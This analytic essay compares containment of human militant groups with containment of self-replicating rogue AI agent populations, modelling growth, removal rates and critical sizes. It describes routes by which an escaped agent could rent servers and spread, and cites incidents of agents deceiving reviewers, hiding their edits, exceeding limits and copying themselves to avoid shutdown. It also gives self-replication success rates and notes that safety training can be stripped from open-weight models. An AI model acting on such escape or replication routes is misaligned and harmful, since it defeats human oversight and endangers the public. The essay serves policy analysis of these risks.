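# Why containing rogue AI populations differs from containing human militant groups

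## Containing a threat without ending it, and what a rogue AI population would be

Managed-threat doctrine is the policy of using continuing pressure to keep the threat from a hostile group tolerable, without expecting to end it. Governments have followed it, under various names, against insurgents, terrorist organisations, drug gangs and the Mafia. Most of the pressure is degradation, in which soldiers or police remove the group's members, leaders, money and equipment so that it can do less. The group recovers part of what it lost, and the state repeats the process. A newer question is whether the same policy could contain AI systems that copy themselves and run without anyone's permission. The answer depends on how much of the policy's success against human groups comes from their members being human.

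Israel's policy towards Hamas in Gaza before October 2023 is probably the best-known case of containment in counterterrorism. Between 2008 and 2021 Israel fought four short campaigns there to destroy rockets and tunnels, kill commanders and gain a few years of relative quiet, but not to remove Hamas from power. In 2014 Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, two Israeli scholars of strategy, described this approach as "mowing the grass", which implies that the threat will return. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli government abandoned the policy and declared that it would destroy the organisation.

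The policing of the New York Mafia has followed a similar pattern for forty years. In 1986 federal prosecutors convicted the bosses of three of the city's five Mafia families in a single trial. In January 2011 they charged more than 120 people in one day. All five families still exist, and no prosecutor promises to eliminate them, but they have far less control over construction, trucking and waste collection than they had in the 1980s.

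Eradication differs from management because it aims to eliminate the threat entirely, as when Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers as a fighting force in 2009. A settlement ends the violence by giving the group terms it will accept, as the Good Friday Agreement did in Northern Ireland in 1998. Neglect is harder to tell from management, since in both cases the state lives with a group that survives. One way to tell them apart is that a managed group would grow if the police or the army withdrew, whereas a neglected one would carry on much as before.

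The state decides what counts as "tolerable", and people who live close to the violence may disagree. In making that judgement, the state also assumes that it can see roughly how strong the group is and that the group will be about as dangerous next year as it is this year. Officials rarely need to spell out these assumptions when the group consists of people.

Defenders already contain threats that spread through software without ending them. Cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage a year, yet the AI safety writer Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls it "largely manageable". According to Sourbut, much of the defenders' work is finding weaknesses at least as soon as the attackers do and patching them. But people are still behind nearly all cybercrime, and the police can sometimes arrest them.

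### Models, weights, instances and agents

The AI models at issue here are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, usually text, into an output. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.

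Each time someone loads the file and runs it, they start an instance, which is one running copy with its own memory of what it has done. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. They start with the same skills, but one instance has no record of another's work unless a message or file passes between them.

An AI agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and tools, carries out each command the model produces (such as searching the web, running code or sending a message), returns the result and asks for the next step. The loop can go on for hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, emphasizes that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can take actions that directly affect the systems they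 connect to.

Most leading companies keep their best weights secret and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download. Publication is irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a state tried to eradicate agents built on an open-weight model, it could shut down every running instance it found, but copies of the weights would remain on private disks around the world and could be used to start more. This is one reason a government may fall back on managing the threat, despite the drawbacks of that policy.

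### What counts as a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run without any human's authorisation and can increase their own number. An agent could copy its model's weights to another computer and start a new instance there. It could also start another agent on a model that somebody else already hosts, by copying only its instructions and notes. The second method takes far fewer resources, but the host can close the account.

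The rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline of AI development, uses nearly the same definition: self-replicating AI systems that operate without human oversight. In the story, these systems first appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and number about 100,000 instances by November. About 70% of them pursue income, 20% cyberwarfare, 7% miscellaneous goals and 3% destruction. These percentages are invented, but they show how the word "militant" can mislead, since most of the imagined population would look like organised crime to a police force.

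Newspapers have used "rogue AI" for several things that fall outside the definition, including single agents that misbehave. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win over the person who had to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to the institute's report, which Glyn Moody quotes in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). This was alarming, but the institute had started the agent itself, and the agent was not making more agents.

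A break-in or a breakout does not amount to a rogue AI population, which forms only when an escaped agent spreads. Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four types: breaking in, where an AI system gains unauthorised access to someone's computers; breaking out, where it gets past the limits of the environment meant to hold it; full escape; and insider infiltration. Breaking in and breaking out can both happen while the developer still owns the machines on which the agent runs and can switch them off. After a full escape, the developer can no longer do so. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described a possible route in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The system contacts a company that rents out computing power and gets itself running there, either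 as a paying customer or hidden in the account of a customer who has not noticed. It then spreads by hacking more hardware or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

Malware is the closest existing thing to a rogue AI population. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) may contain millions of them. But a criminal normally runs the botnet, takes the profit and decides when to stop, so investigators have someone to look for. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, kept infecting computers for years after its makers had apparently abandoned it, but its code was fixed, so it could not work out a new approach when defenders blocked the old one. The line between criminal tools and rogue AI populations will sometimes blur. If a gang set up AI agents to earn money and the police then arrested the whole gang, the agents might keep earning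 and copying themselves, and they would then meet the definition of a rogue AI population.

None of this requires the agents to hate anyone or to want things the way people do, which matters because the word "rogue" is disputed. Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents in recent incidents did exactly what their training had taught them to do, in test environments with extremely lax security. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Scientific American, saying that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had set its agents a task and they cheated at it. This seems largely right about those incidents, but an agent population would be no easier to remove for lacking an agenda. An agent that copies itself across rented servers to finish a forgotten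 task is as hard to remove as one with its own goals. The dispute does matter for bargaining and threats, which require that the agents be trying to get or keep something.

Writing on AI risk also disagrees about whether loss of control is a threshold or a matter of degree, which affects whether a rogue AI population could be managed at all. Early work treated it as a threshold. Either humans control a sufficiently capable system or they do not, and if they do not, the outcome may be the end of humanity. On that view there is no tolerable level to maintain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, treats it as a matter of degree, with chronic forms as well as sudden ones. It draws on three bands proposed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have consequences at the national level. "Bounded"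 loss of control causes severe damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as such an event can get. Managed-threat doctrine could apply to the first two bands but not the third, so much of the case for or against it depends on whether a population that starts in a lower band would stay there.

### Where things stand in December 2026

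Agents have broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, most famously in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models have also copied themselves in laboratories. In experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai, described in WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models did so when researchers prompted them to avoid being shut down. No public report has shown agents doing both and sustaining a population in the wild. On 9 October Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". At the end of that month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) described self-replication as a future development, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects soon. The 100,000 rogue instances that the fictional timeline predicted for November have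 not appeared.

The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small population that paid its bills and attacked nobody might go unnoticed for some time. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what the systems can do. Poor detection is also a problem for management, since a state cannot hold a group at a level it has no means of measuring.

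The record of breakouts shows where they come from. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of agents acting beyond their approved limits between January 2025 and September 2026. In 13, the agents carried on instead of stopping, and in 20, the surrounding system allowed the forbidden action to take effect. Developers' figures also imply that agents coordinated in unauthorized ways about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved, which fits Woodward's picture of cheating better than an attempt to escape.

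Bouke writes the chance of an escape at any one attempt as a product,

$$e = a \times b,$$

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. ("Escape" here means any effect outside the approved limits, so it includes much less than a full escape.) Halving either number halves the risk per attempt, but small risks mount up. Take an agent that has, at each attempt, a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing its task properly. Within ten attempts it escapes about 9% of the time. Ten such agents, if their runs are independent, produce at least one escape about 62% of the time, and companies now run agents by the thousand.

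A run of Bouke's model ends when an agent escapes. A rogue population could grow from that point, because the escaped agent could start further agents, and those could start others. Better test environments lower the chance of the first escape but do nothing about agents that are already out. To deal with those agents, officials and researchers have begun to borrow from the fight against militants.

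### The comparison with militants

Researchers began describing AI in terms borrowed from terrorism and insurgency before the incidents occurred. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, October 2024), a concept note for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reviews how terrorists might use AI, from drones to propaganda. Its final section considers AI "as an Uncontrolled Weapon or 'Terrorist'" in its own right. RAND, an American research institute, has since run an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior US officials.

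Cook and colleagues put the word "terrorist" in quotation marks, and the reason is clear from their glossary. They define terrorism as unlawful violence, or the threat of it, in pursuit of political, ideological, religious or other goals, with the aim of creating fear and sending a message to an audience beyond the victims. They write that an AI system might cause terror without any ideological motive. As remedies, they report calls for slower development, government standards and an international AI safety organisation, all of which act on the companies that build AI systems. They don't discuss raids, sanctions, informers or amnesties, and they leave open whether such counterterrorism methods would work.

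Those methods depend on militants being human. A group has to find, persuade and train each new member, which limits how fast it can replace its losses. When members die, the group loses much of what they knew. Those who survive get tired, grow older and start to think about their families. A government may be able to grant some of what they are fighting for, and most of them fear losing something, so a threat can change what they do. These factors all help keep a group small or quiet between rounds of pressure.

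Copying and self-improvement put each of these in doubt. An agent with access to its weights and a spare computer can produce another agent about as fast as the file will transfer, and the new one is already fully trained. A population could also become more capable by improving its own code or moving to a stronger model when one becomes available. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a stolen model leaks in early 2027 and replaces most of the rogue AIs then running, and the population grows to about a million. A government that had judged the earlier population tolerable would have to reassess, because it would now face a different and more capable opponent.

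## When pressure holds a group at a low level

The case for living with a weakened enemy rests on seven premises. The first five are the human factors described above:

1. Recruits are scarce.
2. Losses last.
3. Members tire, and some leave.
4. The state can meet some of the group's aims.
5. Threats work.
6. The group improves no faster than the people fighting it.
7. The country could bear the worst attack that the group could carry out at the tolerated level.

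Premises 1 to 3 concern the group's size. If they hold, steady pressure keeps the group small. Premises 4 and 5 concern what the remaining members choose to do with the strength they have. Premises 6 and 7 concern how much damage a group of a given size can cause, and if either is false, a small group may still be dangerous.

A government can follow the policy without relying on all seven premises. Inbar and Shamir's *Mowing the Grass* (2013, in print 2014) treats Israel's conflict as intractable, with no settlement expected, so premise 4 is not needed. Israel hoped its occasional large operations would deter its enemies for a while, but it relied mainly on degrading them, so its policy depended unusually heavily on the premises about numbers and damage.

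The American record after 2001 is the usual evidence that tolerating a weakened enemy can succeed. HSToday's *The Good Enough Doctrine*, an extract from a 2021 essay by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, describes al-Qaeda and Islamic State as much weaker than they had been and notes that the United States had avoided another attack on the scale of 9/11. Neither group had disappeared. The New York Times reporters Schmitt and Shanker were more cautious. They called terrorism and counterterrorism a "New Darwinism" in which both sides evolve, and warned that the United States could not count on being lucky every time.

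Israel's containment of Hamas broke down on 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240. Premises 6 and 7 both failed in this case. Inbar and Bacharach (2024) argue in *The Perils of Containment\Restraint in Israel's National Security Behavior* that restraint gives an adversary time to arm and gets everyone used to rising violence. Hamas had extended the range of its missiles over the years, while Israel's missile defences eased the public pressure on politicians to respond.

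Keeping a group small may support premise 7 less than one would expect. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) compared terrorist groups' sizes with their attacks between 1998 and 2005, then traced the attack histories of 910 groups back to 1968. Larger groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were not systematically deadlier. A state that holds a group at a tenth of its former size can therefore expect fewer attacks, and so a lower chance of a very deadly one in any given year, but it can't assume the worst attack will be a tenth as deadly.

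### Steady recruitment

The premises about numbers translate into simple arithmetic. Imagine a group that gains *R* recruits a month, whatever its size, and loses a share *m* of its members each month to arrest, death and resignation. That share is its removal rate. The size of the group, *N*, changes according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = R - mN,$$

and it stops changing when gains equal losses, at *N* = *R*/*m*. With 100 recruits a month and a removal rate of 5%, the group settles at 2,000 members. If the police raise the removal rate to 10%, it settles at 1,000. These are illustrative figures, but the pattern holds for any others: more pressure always buys a smaller group, and doubling the removal rate halves it. The group never reaches zero while anyone is still joining, so a policy of managing it makes sense.

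Pressure can also bring in recruits. Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of Counter-Terrorism Tactics*, use a model that divides counterterrorism into "fire", such as drone strikes and blockades, which harms bystanders and increases recruitment, and "water", such as arrests based on intelligence, which costs more but does not provoke people to join. They choose the model's settings so that fire adds 20 to 30% to recruitment. In the imaginary group, a 30% increase would mean 130 recruits a month, and a removal rate of 10% would leave 1,300 members instead of 1,000, so the extra pressure would still shrink the group, but by less.

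Bayón and colleagues then look for the policy that minimises the total cost of terrorism and of fighting it. In their main example, that policy holds the group at about 62% of the size it would reach if the government did nothing. Another stable solution applies to groups already below about 6% of that size, for which the best policy uses no fire. This is about as much support as the mathematics gives to managed-threat doctrine. But the model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of terrorists, so it takes premise 7 for granted. A small group capable of one catastrophic attack would need a different calculation.

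Recovery is slow under steady recruitment. Suppose an operation cuts the group of 2,000 to 200, a tenth of its settled size, and the removal rate then returns to 5%. The group needs ln(1.8)/0.05, or about 12 months, to climb back to 1,000. During that year the group is much weaker than usual, and the state can gather intelligence or prepare the next operation. Gibilisco (2023), in *Mowing the grass*, models this cycle as a game in which governments destroy capacity and then enjoy quiet while the group rebuilds. Much of an operation's value to the government depends on how long the quiet lasts.

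### Copying

Agents that copy themselves don't arrive at a fixed number a month. Each one can start others, so a larger population adds more. The standard way to write this, borrowed from ecology, is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = bN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - mN.$$

Here *b* is the replacement rate, the number of new copies that each existing agent adds in a week while resources are plentiful. *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available computers, money and access can support. As *N* approaches *K*, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and copying slows down. Setting the whole expression to zero shows where the population settles:

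$$N = K\left(1 - \frac{m}{b}\right).$$

If *m* is larger than *b*, the population dies out. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the same condition from the agents' side. They describe AI systems that would earn money, rent servers and start new instances of themselves, and they write that such a lineage persists when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

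that is, when it brings new working instances online faster than others shut them down. Their rule settles whether a population survives, but a government that hopes to manage the threat also needs to know how large the surviving population will be.

The table uses a replacement rate of 0.5 a week, so that each agent starts a new one about every two weeks, and a carrying capacity of 10,000. Both numbers are illustrative. The table shows where the population settles at four removal rates, and how long it takes to recover from 10% to 50% of that level after a successful operation. The last column adds 10 new escapes a week.

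| Removal rate (per week) | Settled population | Recovery from 10% to 50% | Settled population with 10 escapes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8,000 | 5.5 weeks | about 8,020 |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 8.8 weeks | about 5,040 |
| 0.45 | 1,000 | 44 weeks | about 1,170 |
| 0.55 | 0 | none | about 170 |

Doubling the pressure on the human group halved it, but doubling the removal rate for the AI population from 0.10 to 0.20 only reduces it from 8,000 to 6,000. The same 0.10 increase, from 0.45 to 0.55, takes it from 1,000 to zero. Keeping the population stable and small, say below a tenth of the carrying capacity, requires a removal rate between 0.45 and 0.50, because thousands of agents remain at lower rates and the population dies out at higher ones.

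It would be hard to stay inside such a narrow band on purpose. Defenders would have to know the replacement rate to within a few per cent, and it might not stay put. If it rose by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, while the removal rate stayed at 0.45, the settled population would go from 1,000 to 2,500. A fifth more recruits would make the human group only a fifth larger. (A stronger model could raise the replacement rate by much more than that.)

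The recovery times are less one-sided. At a removal rate of 0.10, the AI population is back to half its settled size in five and a half weeks, compared with 12 months for the militants. At 0.45 it takes 44 weeks, because removals cancel nearly all the growth. Pressure close to the threshold therefore slows recovery as well as shrinking the population, but only for as long as it continues. If defenders holding the population at 1,000 agents let the removal rate fall to 0.10, there would be 4,000 within five weeks. Police forces do become less attentive after a success, and against militants this usually does little harm.

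### Why computer viruses stayed rare

Real computer viruses seem to contradict the claim that low levels are hard to hold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, examined viruses of the 1990s with a standard epidemic model. In that model, the infected share of machines settles at one minus the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate, which has the same algebra as the copying formula. Successful viruses typically infected about one computer in 1,000, or fewer. Their characteristic lifetime was still about 14 months for some types and six to nine months for others, although antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks.

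A virus in this model would settle at one in 1,000 machines only if its cure rate were within 0.1% of its infection rate. It is hard to believe that every surviving virus happened to have such closely matched rates. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani blame the model's assumption that all machines have roughly the same number of contacts. On the real internet, most machines have few contacts and a handful have an enormous number. These hubs can keep a virus alive at a low level when it would die out in a more evenly connected network. An idealised network of this kind has no threshold, so some infection persists however weakly the virus spreads. Protecting machines at random does little good, but measures that exploit the uneven connections can work.

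This weakens the narrow-band argument but doesn't refute it. An agent population that spread along contacts, for instance by hacking from one company's network into its suppliers' networks, might well persist at a low level under a wide range of removal rates, as the viruses did. A population that rented its servers would depend much less on who was connected to whom, so the simple formula would probably describe it better.

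### Repeated escapes

A population can also stay low without fine balancing if new agents keep escaping, as the table's last column shows. At a removal rate of 0.55, agents disappear slightly faster than they replace themselves, so each lineage dies out, as Qu and colleagues' rule implies. But escapes keep starting new lineages, and with 10 escapes a week the population settles near 170. It would stay there as long as the escapes continued.

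When the population is far below its carrying capacity, its settled size is roughly the number of escapes divided by the gap between the removal rate and the replacement rate. In this example that is 10/0.05, or 200, which crowding reduces to about 170. This is the militants' formula with escapes in place of recruits, and here too more pressure always means a smaller population. Raising the removal rate to 0.7 reduces the population to about 50. Halving escapes to five a week, at the original removal rate, would leave about 90 agents.

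Such a leak is plausible because small chances of escape add up across thousands of agents. People might also release agents deliberately. Qu and colleagues suggest that someone could launch a self-funding agent for profit, or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin, and then lose interest or disappear. With an open-weight model, anyone could launch another after each clean-up. A low level of rogue agents could therefore persist for years even if defenders were beating every population they found. This version of the problem most resembles ordinary policing, but it arises only if defenders can remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves.

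### When cooperation creates a critical size

All of this assumes that an agent is as good at making copies in a population of 10 as in a population of 1,000. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published in October, drop that assumption. Their agents share discoveries and divide up the work of breaking into computers, so a larger population succeeds more often. They write

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu\right],$$

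where τ is the time that one joint attempt to add agents takes, *p*(*N*) is the chance that *N* agents working together succeed, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost during the attempt. The population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. Because *p*(*N*) rises with *N*, there can be a critical size: a smaller population dwindles, and a larger one takes off, although no individual agent has become any more capable.

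Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with Edith Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. For the agents, Crawley and Tanaka derive the form of *p*(*N*) by treating a break-in as a search through many possible sequences of steps. Each doubling of the population cuts the remaining chance of failure by a constant proportion, and a number β measures how strongly cooperation helps. The critical size is then

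$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate measured in a test with *N*<sub>ref</sub> agents. In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. The population needs 20% to sustain itself, so the laboratory concludes that it would die out. With β at 0.035, however, the same agents would take off if there were more than about 463 of them.

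The model assumes that the share of agents lost stays constant as the population grows, although a large population might attract more attention. It also assumes that computers, stolen credentials and other resources never run short, so a population above the critical size grows without limit. Crawley and Tanaka call it a "toy theory" and do not intend it to give precise predictions. In one variant they try, a shared bottleneck limits how much work the agents can usefully combine, and the critical size in the example rises to about 550. In another, agents in a large population interfere with one another, so the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents, and would settle at the upper figure.

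If something like this is right, the state can no longer choose a level at which to hold the population, because the population does not settle at the critical size. The state has to keep it well below that size, and pressure helps by raising the critical size. In the example, raising the removal rate by a quarter lifts the critical size from 463 to about 2,900, and lowering the rate by a quarter cuts the critical size to about 80. A modest lapse in pressure could therefore suddenly turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Escapes also become more dangerous. Suppose that a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and that a fifth of the agents are lost in each round. A steady leak of five new agents a round would then push the population past the critical size. In the simpler copying model, a leak of that kind only produced a small, stable remnant.

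Nobody knows the critical size for real agents, or whether there is one. The closest public evidence that Crawley and Tanaka found is OpenAI's results for teams of one, four and 16 agents on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. Fitting their curve to those results gives values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, the critical size in the example falls from about 1,800 agents to fewer than 90. These numbers come from only three team sizes, on a task that doesn't involve adding agents. OpenAI has deployed about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than the 16 in the largest team tested.

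### Militants also recruit militants

Human groups also grow by contagion, since members bring in friends and successful attacks bring in strangers. A formula with a fixed number of recruits therefore makes militants look easier to contain than they are. Clauset and Gleditsch found evidence consistent with this feedback loop. The median gap between a group's attacks fell from 124 days after the first attack to 35 days by the twelfth, which they attribute to recruitment. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) reviews models that treat extremism as an epidemic. In an early one, radicals disappear if people abandon the first stage of sympathy faster than they enter it, which is similar to the rule that copying must outpace takedown.

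Contagion can even give human groups a tipping point. Gutfraind (2008), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, assumes that a group recruits in proportion to its strength while the authorities remove a fixed number of people in each period. In a simplified version where a group grows by 2% a month and the police arrest 40 members a month, a group of 2,000 stays the same size, one of 1,900 collapses and one of 2,100 grows without limit. The tipping point arises because the police can make only so many arrests, not because of cooperation.

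The objection is correct. It also shows that the copying formula favors defenders by assuming they can remove the same share of agents however many there are. Real defenders have limited staff. If they could shut down only 100 agents a week, a population with a replacement rate of 0.5 would grow faster than they could remove it once it passed roughly 200 agents.

Rogue AI populations and human militant groups differ mostly in how fast they can grow. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, model cartel recruitment as contagion and estimate that the cartels recruited 19,300 people in 2021, when they had roughly 170,000 members. That is about 11% a year, so without any losses their numbers would take around six years to double. In the model, doubling arrests still leaves the cartels 6% larger by 2027, whereas halving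 recruitment makes them 11% smaller. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that the size estimates depend on an assumption about what share of Mexico's killings are deaths of cartel members. This assumption matters, but even if cartels recruited five times as fast as estimated, doubling would take more than a year.

Other evidence also suggests that human contagion takes years. Clauset and Gleditsch found that groups that reached a twelfth attack took a median of 4.4 years to get there from their first. Chuang and D'Orsogna cite a study of 68 American radicals inspired by al-Qaeda, who typically spent four or five years in the earliest stage of radicalization and up to three more in the later ones. Human contagion may also weaken as it spreads. The model that Bayón and colleagues use assumes that a group twice as large recruits less than twice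 as many people, so there is no threshold rate of loss above which the group dies out. Leaving aside any backlash, doubling the total rate of loss shrinks the group to a sixteenth of its size.

Gutfraind's equations have no stable level, yet many real groups seem to have one. He suggests that governments put in more effort as a threat grows, that groups run into limits on money, training or recruits, or that the groups are changing so slowly that they only look stable. Agents would run into limits too, but perhaps only at an intolerable size. Governments need time to match their effort to the threat. If a cartel population grows by a few per cent a year, a government can hire more police over several budgets. At a replacement rate of 0.5 a week and a removal rate of 0.1, a small population of agents would double about every 12 days, so defenders would need to have staff, legal powers and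 the cooperation of hosting companies in place before the growth began.

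## Recruitment: finding people versus making copies

Human militant groups grow slowly partly because they have to hide. If they advertised for recruits, undercover police would soon apply, so they look among the relatives, friends and prison acquaintances of members. Few of these people are suitable. Many people sympathise with an armed cause, but most of them would not kill for it or risk prison.

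Any newcomer could be an informer. If 1% of volunteers secretly work for the police, a group that admits ten has about a 10% chance of letting in at least one informer, and a group that admits a hundred has about a 63% chance. Groups respond by vetting, which takes time and turns away people who would have been useful. The New York Mafia admitted a man only if existing members vouched for him. Even so, Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent posing as a jewel thief, spent about five years among the Bonanno family and nearly became a member. His evidence helped convict more than 100 people, and the Mafia murdered the captain who had trusted him.

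Then the group has to train the people it admits. A lookout can start within days, but a bomb-maker may need months of teaching, from someone the group can spare and in a place the police don't know about. A group can skip some of these precautions and grow faster, but it will then have more informers and more failed operations.

### How many recruits Mexico's cartels need

Cartel members can't be counted directly because they belong to secret organisations, so Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope estimated their number from the cartels' losses. In Complexity Science Hub's *Curbing the violence by Mexican cartels*, Prieto-Curiel describes the work, which *Science* published in 2023, as the first scientific attempt to estimate the cartels' size. The three researchers used Mexican figures for murders, missing persons and imprisonments between 2012 and 2022. They assumed that cartel members made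 up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the people sent to prison, which gave about 50,000 members killed and 55,000 jailed over the decade.

They then built a model of the 150 cartels active in 2020, including their alliances and conflicts. Each cartel in the model recruits in proportion to its size. It loses members to fights with rivals, to arrest, and to dropouts and splits, which hurt large cartels most. The settings that best matched the losses implied 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, which would make the cartels together Mexico's fifth-largest employer. Cartel careers tend to be short. Of the 285,000 people who belonged at some point in those ten years, Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that 18% were dead by the end and 20% were in prison.

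They also write that the cartels would have collapsed without 350 to 370 recruits a week. This looks too high by their own figures. Fighting and arrests removed about 12,200 members in 2021, or 235 a week, so 235 recruits a week would have kept membership steady. The cartels recruited about 370 a week that year and grew by about 7,000 members. Either way, the cartels have to find hundreds of willing or frightened people every week to stay the same size.

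Their projections for 2027, compared with 2022, cover deaths as well as membership.

| Policy | Cartel members | Weekly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% more | 40% more |
| Twice as many arrests | 6% more | 8% more |
| Half as much recruitment | 11% fewer | 25% fewer |

Arrests work poorly because in this model, as in Gutfraind's, police remove a fixed number of members a week, however large the cartels grow. A cartel that recruits 10% more than it needs to keep its size steady can survive an increase in arrests of up to 21%. Cutting recruitment works better, but even if nobody joined a cartel again, violence would take three years to fall back to its 2012 level.

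The published range of 160,000 to 185,000 members may be too narrow. It comes from varying the assumed deaths and jailings by about a fifth in each direction, and those assumptions could be off by more. The comparison also leaves out what each policy would cost, and halving recruitment may be much harder than doubling arrests. Rojas objects to the words "the only way" in the study's title, which he reads as an excuse for the Mexican government's hands-off approach to the cartels.

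It is easier to believe the broader finding that a group losing thousands of members a year depends on a steady supply of new ones. This means the state can try to reduce recruitment as well as make arrests. In an interview with AS/COA, an organisation that covers Latin American politics and business, Prieto-Curiel called for social and rehabilitation programmes and for penalties for enlisting people. He noted that some recruits join for money and that cartels force others. Potential recruits are people who might prefer another life, so a government can offer them wages or protection.

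### Fast replacement in wartime

Some groups replace their losses much faster than the cartels do. Hamas recruited between 10,000 and 15,000 members in the first 15 months of its war with Israel, according to US intelligence described by two congressional sources (The Japan Times, 2025). About as many of its fighters died in that time. Israel estimated Hamas's losses at around 20,000 (Ynet, *Hamas has recruited over 10,000 new operatives since October 7, report says*).

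US officials estimated Hamas's pre-war strength at 20,000 to 25,000 fighters, so it replaced between 40% and 75% of its original force in little more than a year, under bombardment. In September 2026, Israel National News' *Hamas still has 30,000 armed terrorists, is rebuilding its arsenal* (2026) gave a figure at least as high as the pre-war estimate, although the two counts may use different definitions of a member.

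So recruits are not always hard to find. Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so it avoided much of the secrecy that slows other groups, and the war gave many young men a reason to join. But many of the new members were young and untrained, and Hamas used them for simple security work, according to the US sources quoted in Dawn. Even at this pace, and with no deaths, Hamas would have needed between 20 months and three years to double in size.

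### Starting new copies

A rogue AI population could grow by starting new copies of its agents or by winning over agents that somebody else is already running. Each new copy needs a computer, or a share of one. An agent that changes sides already has a computer, but the computer's owner can switch the agent off.

A copy needs no vetting or training, because it starts from the same weights as the agent that made it. The hard part is getting it onto a machine. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the clearest experiment on this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Palisade gave agents a single prompt telling them to break into a second machine, copy a model's weights and the surrounding program onto it, and start the model there. An attempt counted as a success if the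 new copy answered requests.

The researchers made the break-in easy. Each target ran a website with one flaw they had planted, had no defences, and held login details that an intruder could find. The prompt also named the machine to attack. The table gives success rates for some of the models, excluding attempts where the model refused.

| Model | Released | Weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
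| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2026 | open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | open | 33% |

Claude and GPT improved a lot within a year, and both companies have released stronger models since. The researchers had Claude and GPT install a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copy themselves, because their own weights are secret. A population that Claude Opus 4.6 started this way would consist of Qwen agents, which are much worse at making further copies.

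Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 attempts. Its success rate was 19% excluding refusals, or 7% if they count as failures. Refusals would slow a population down only if nobody had removed the model's safety training, and that training can be removed from any open-weight model.

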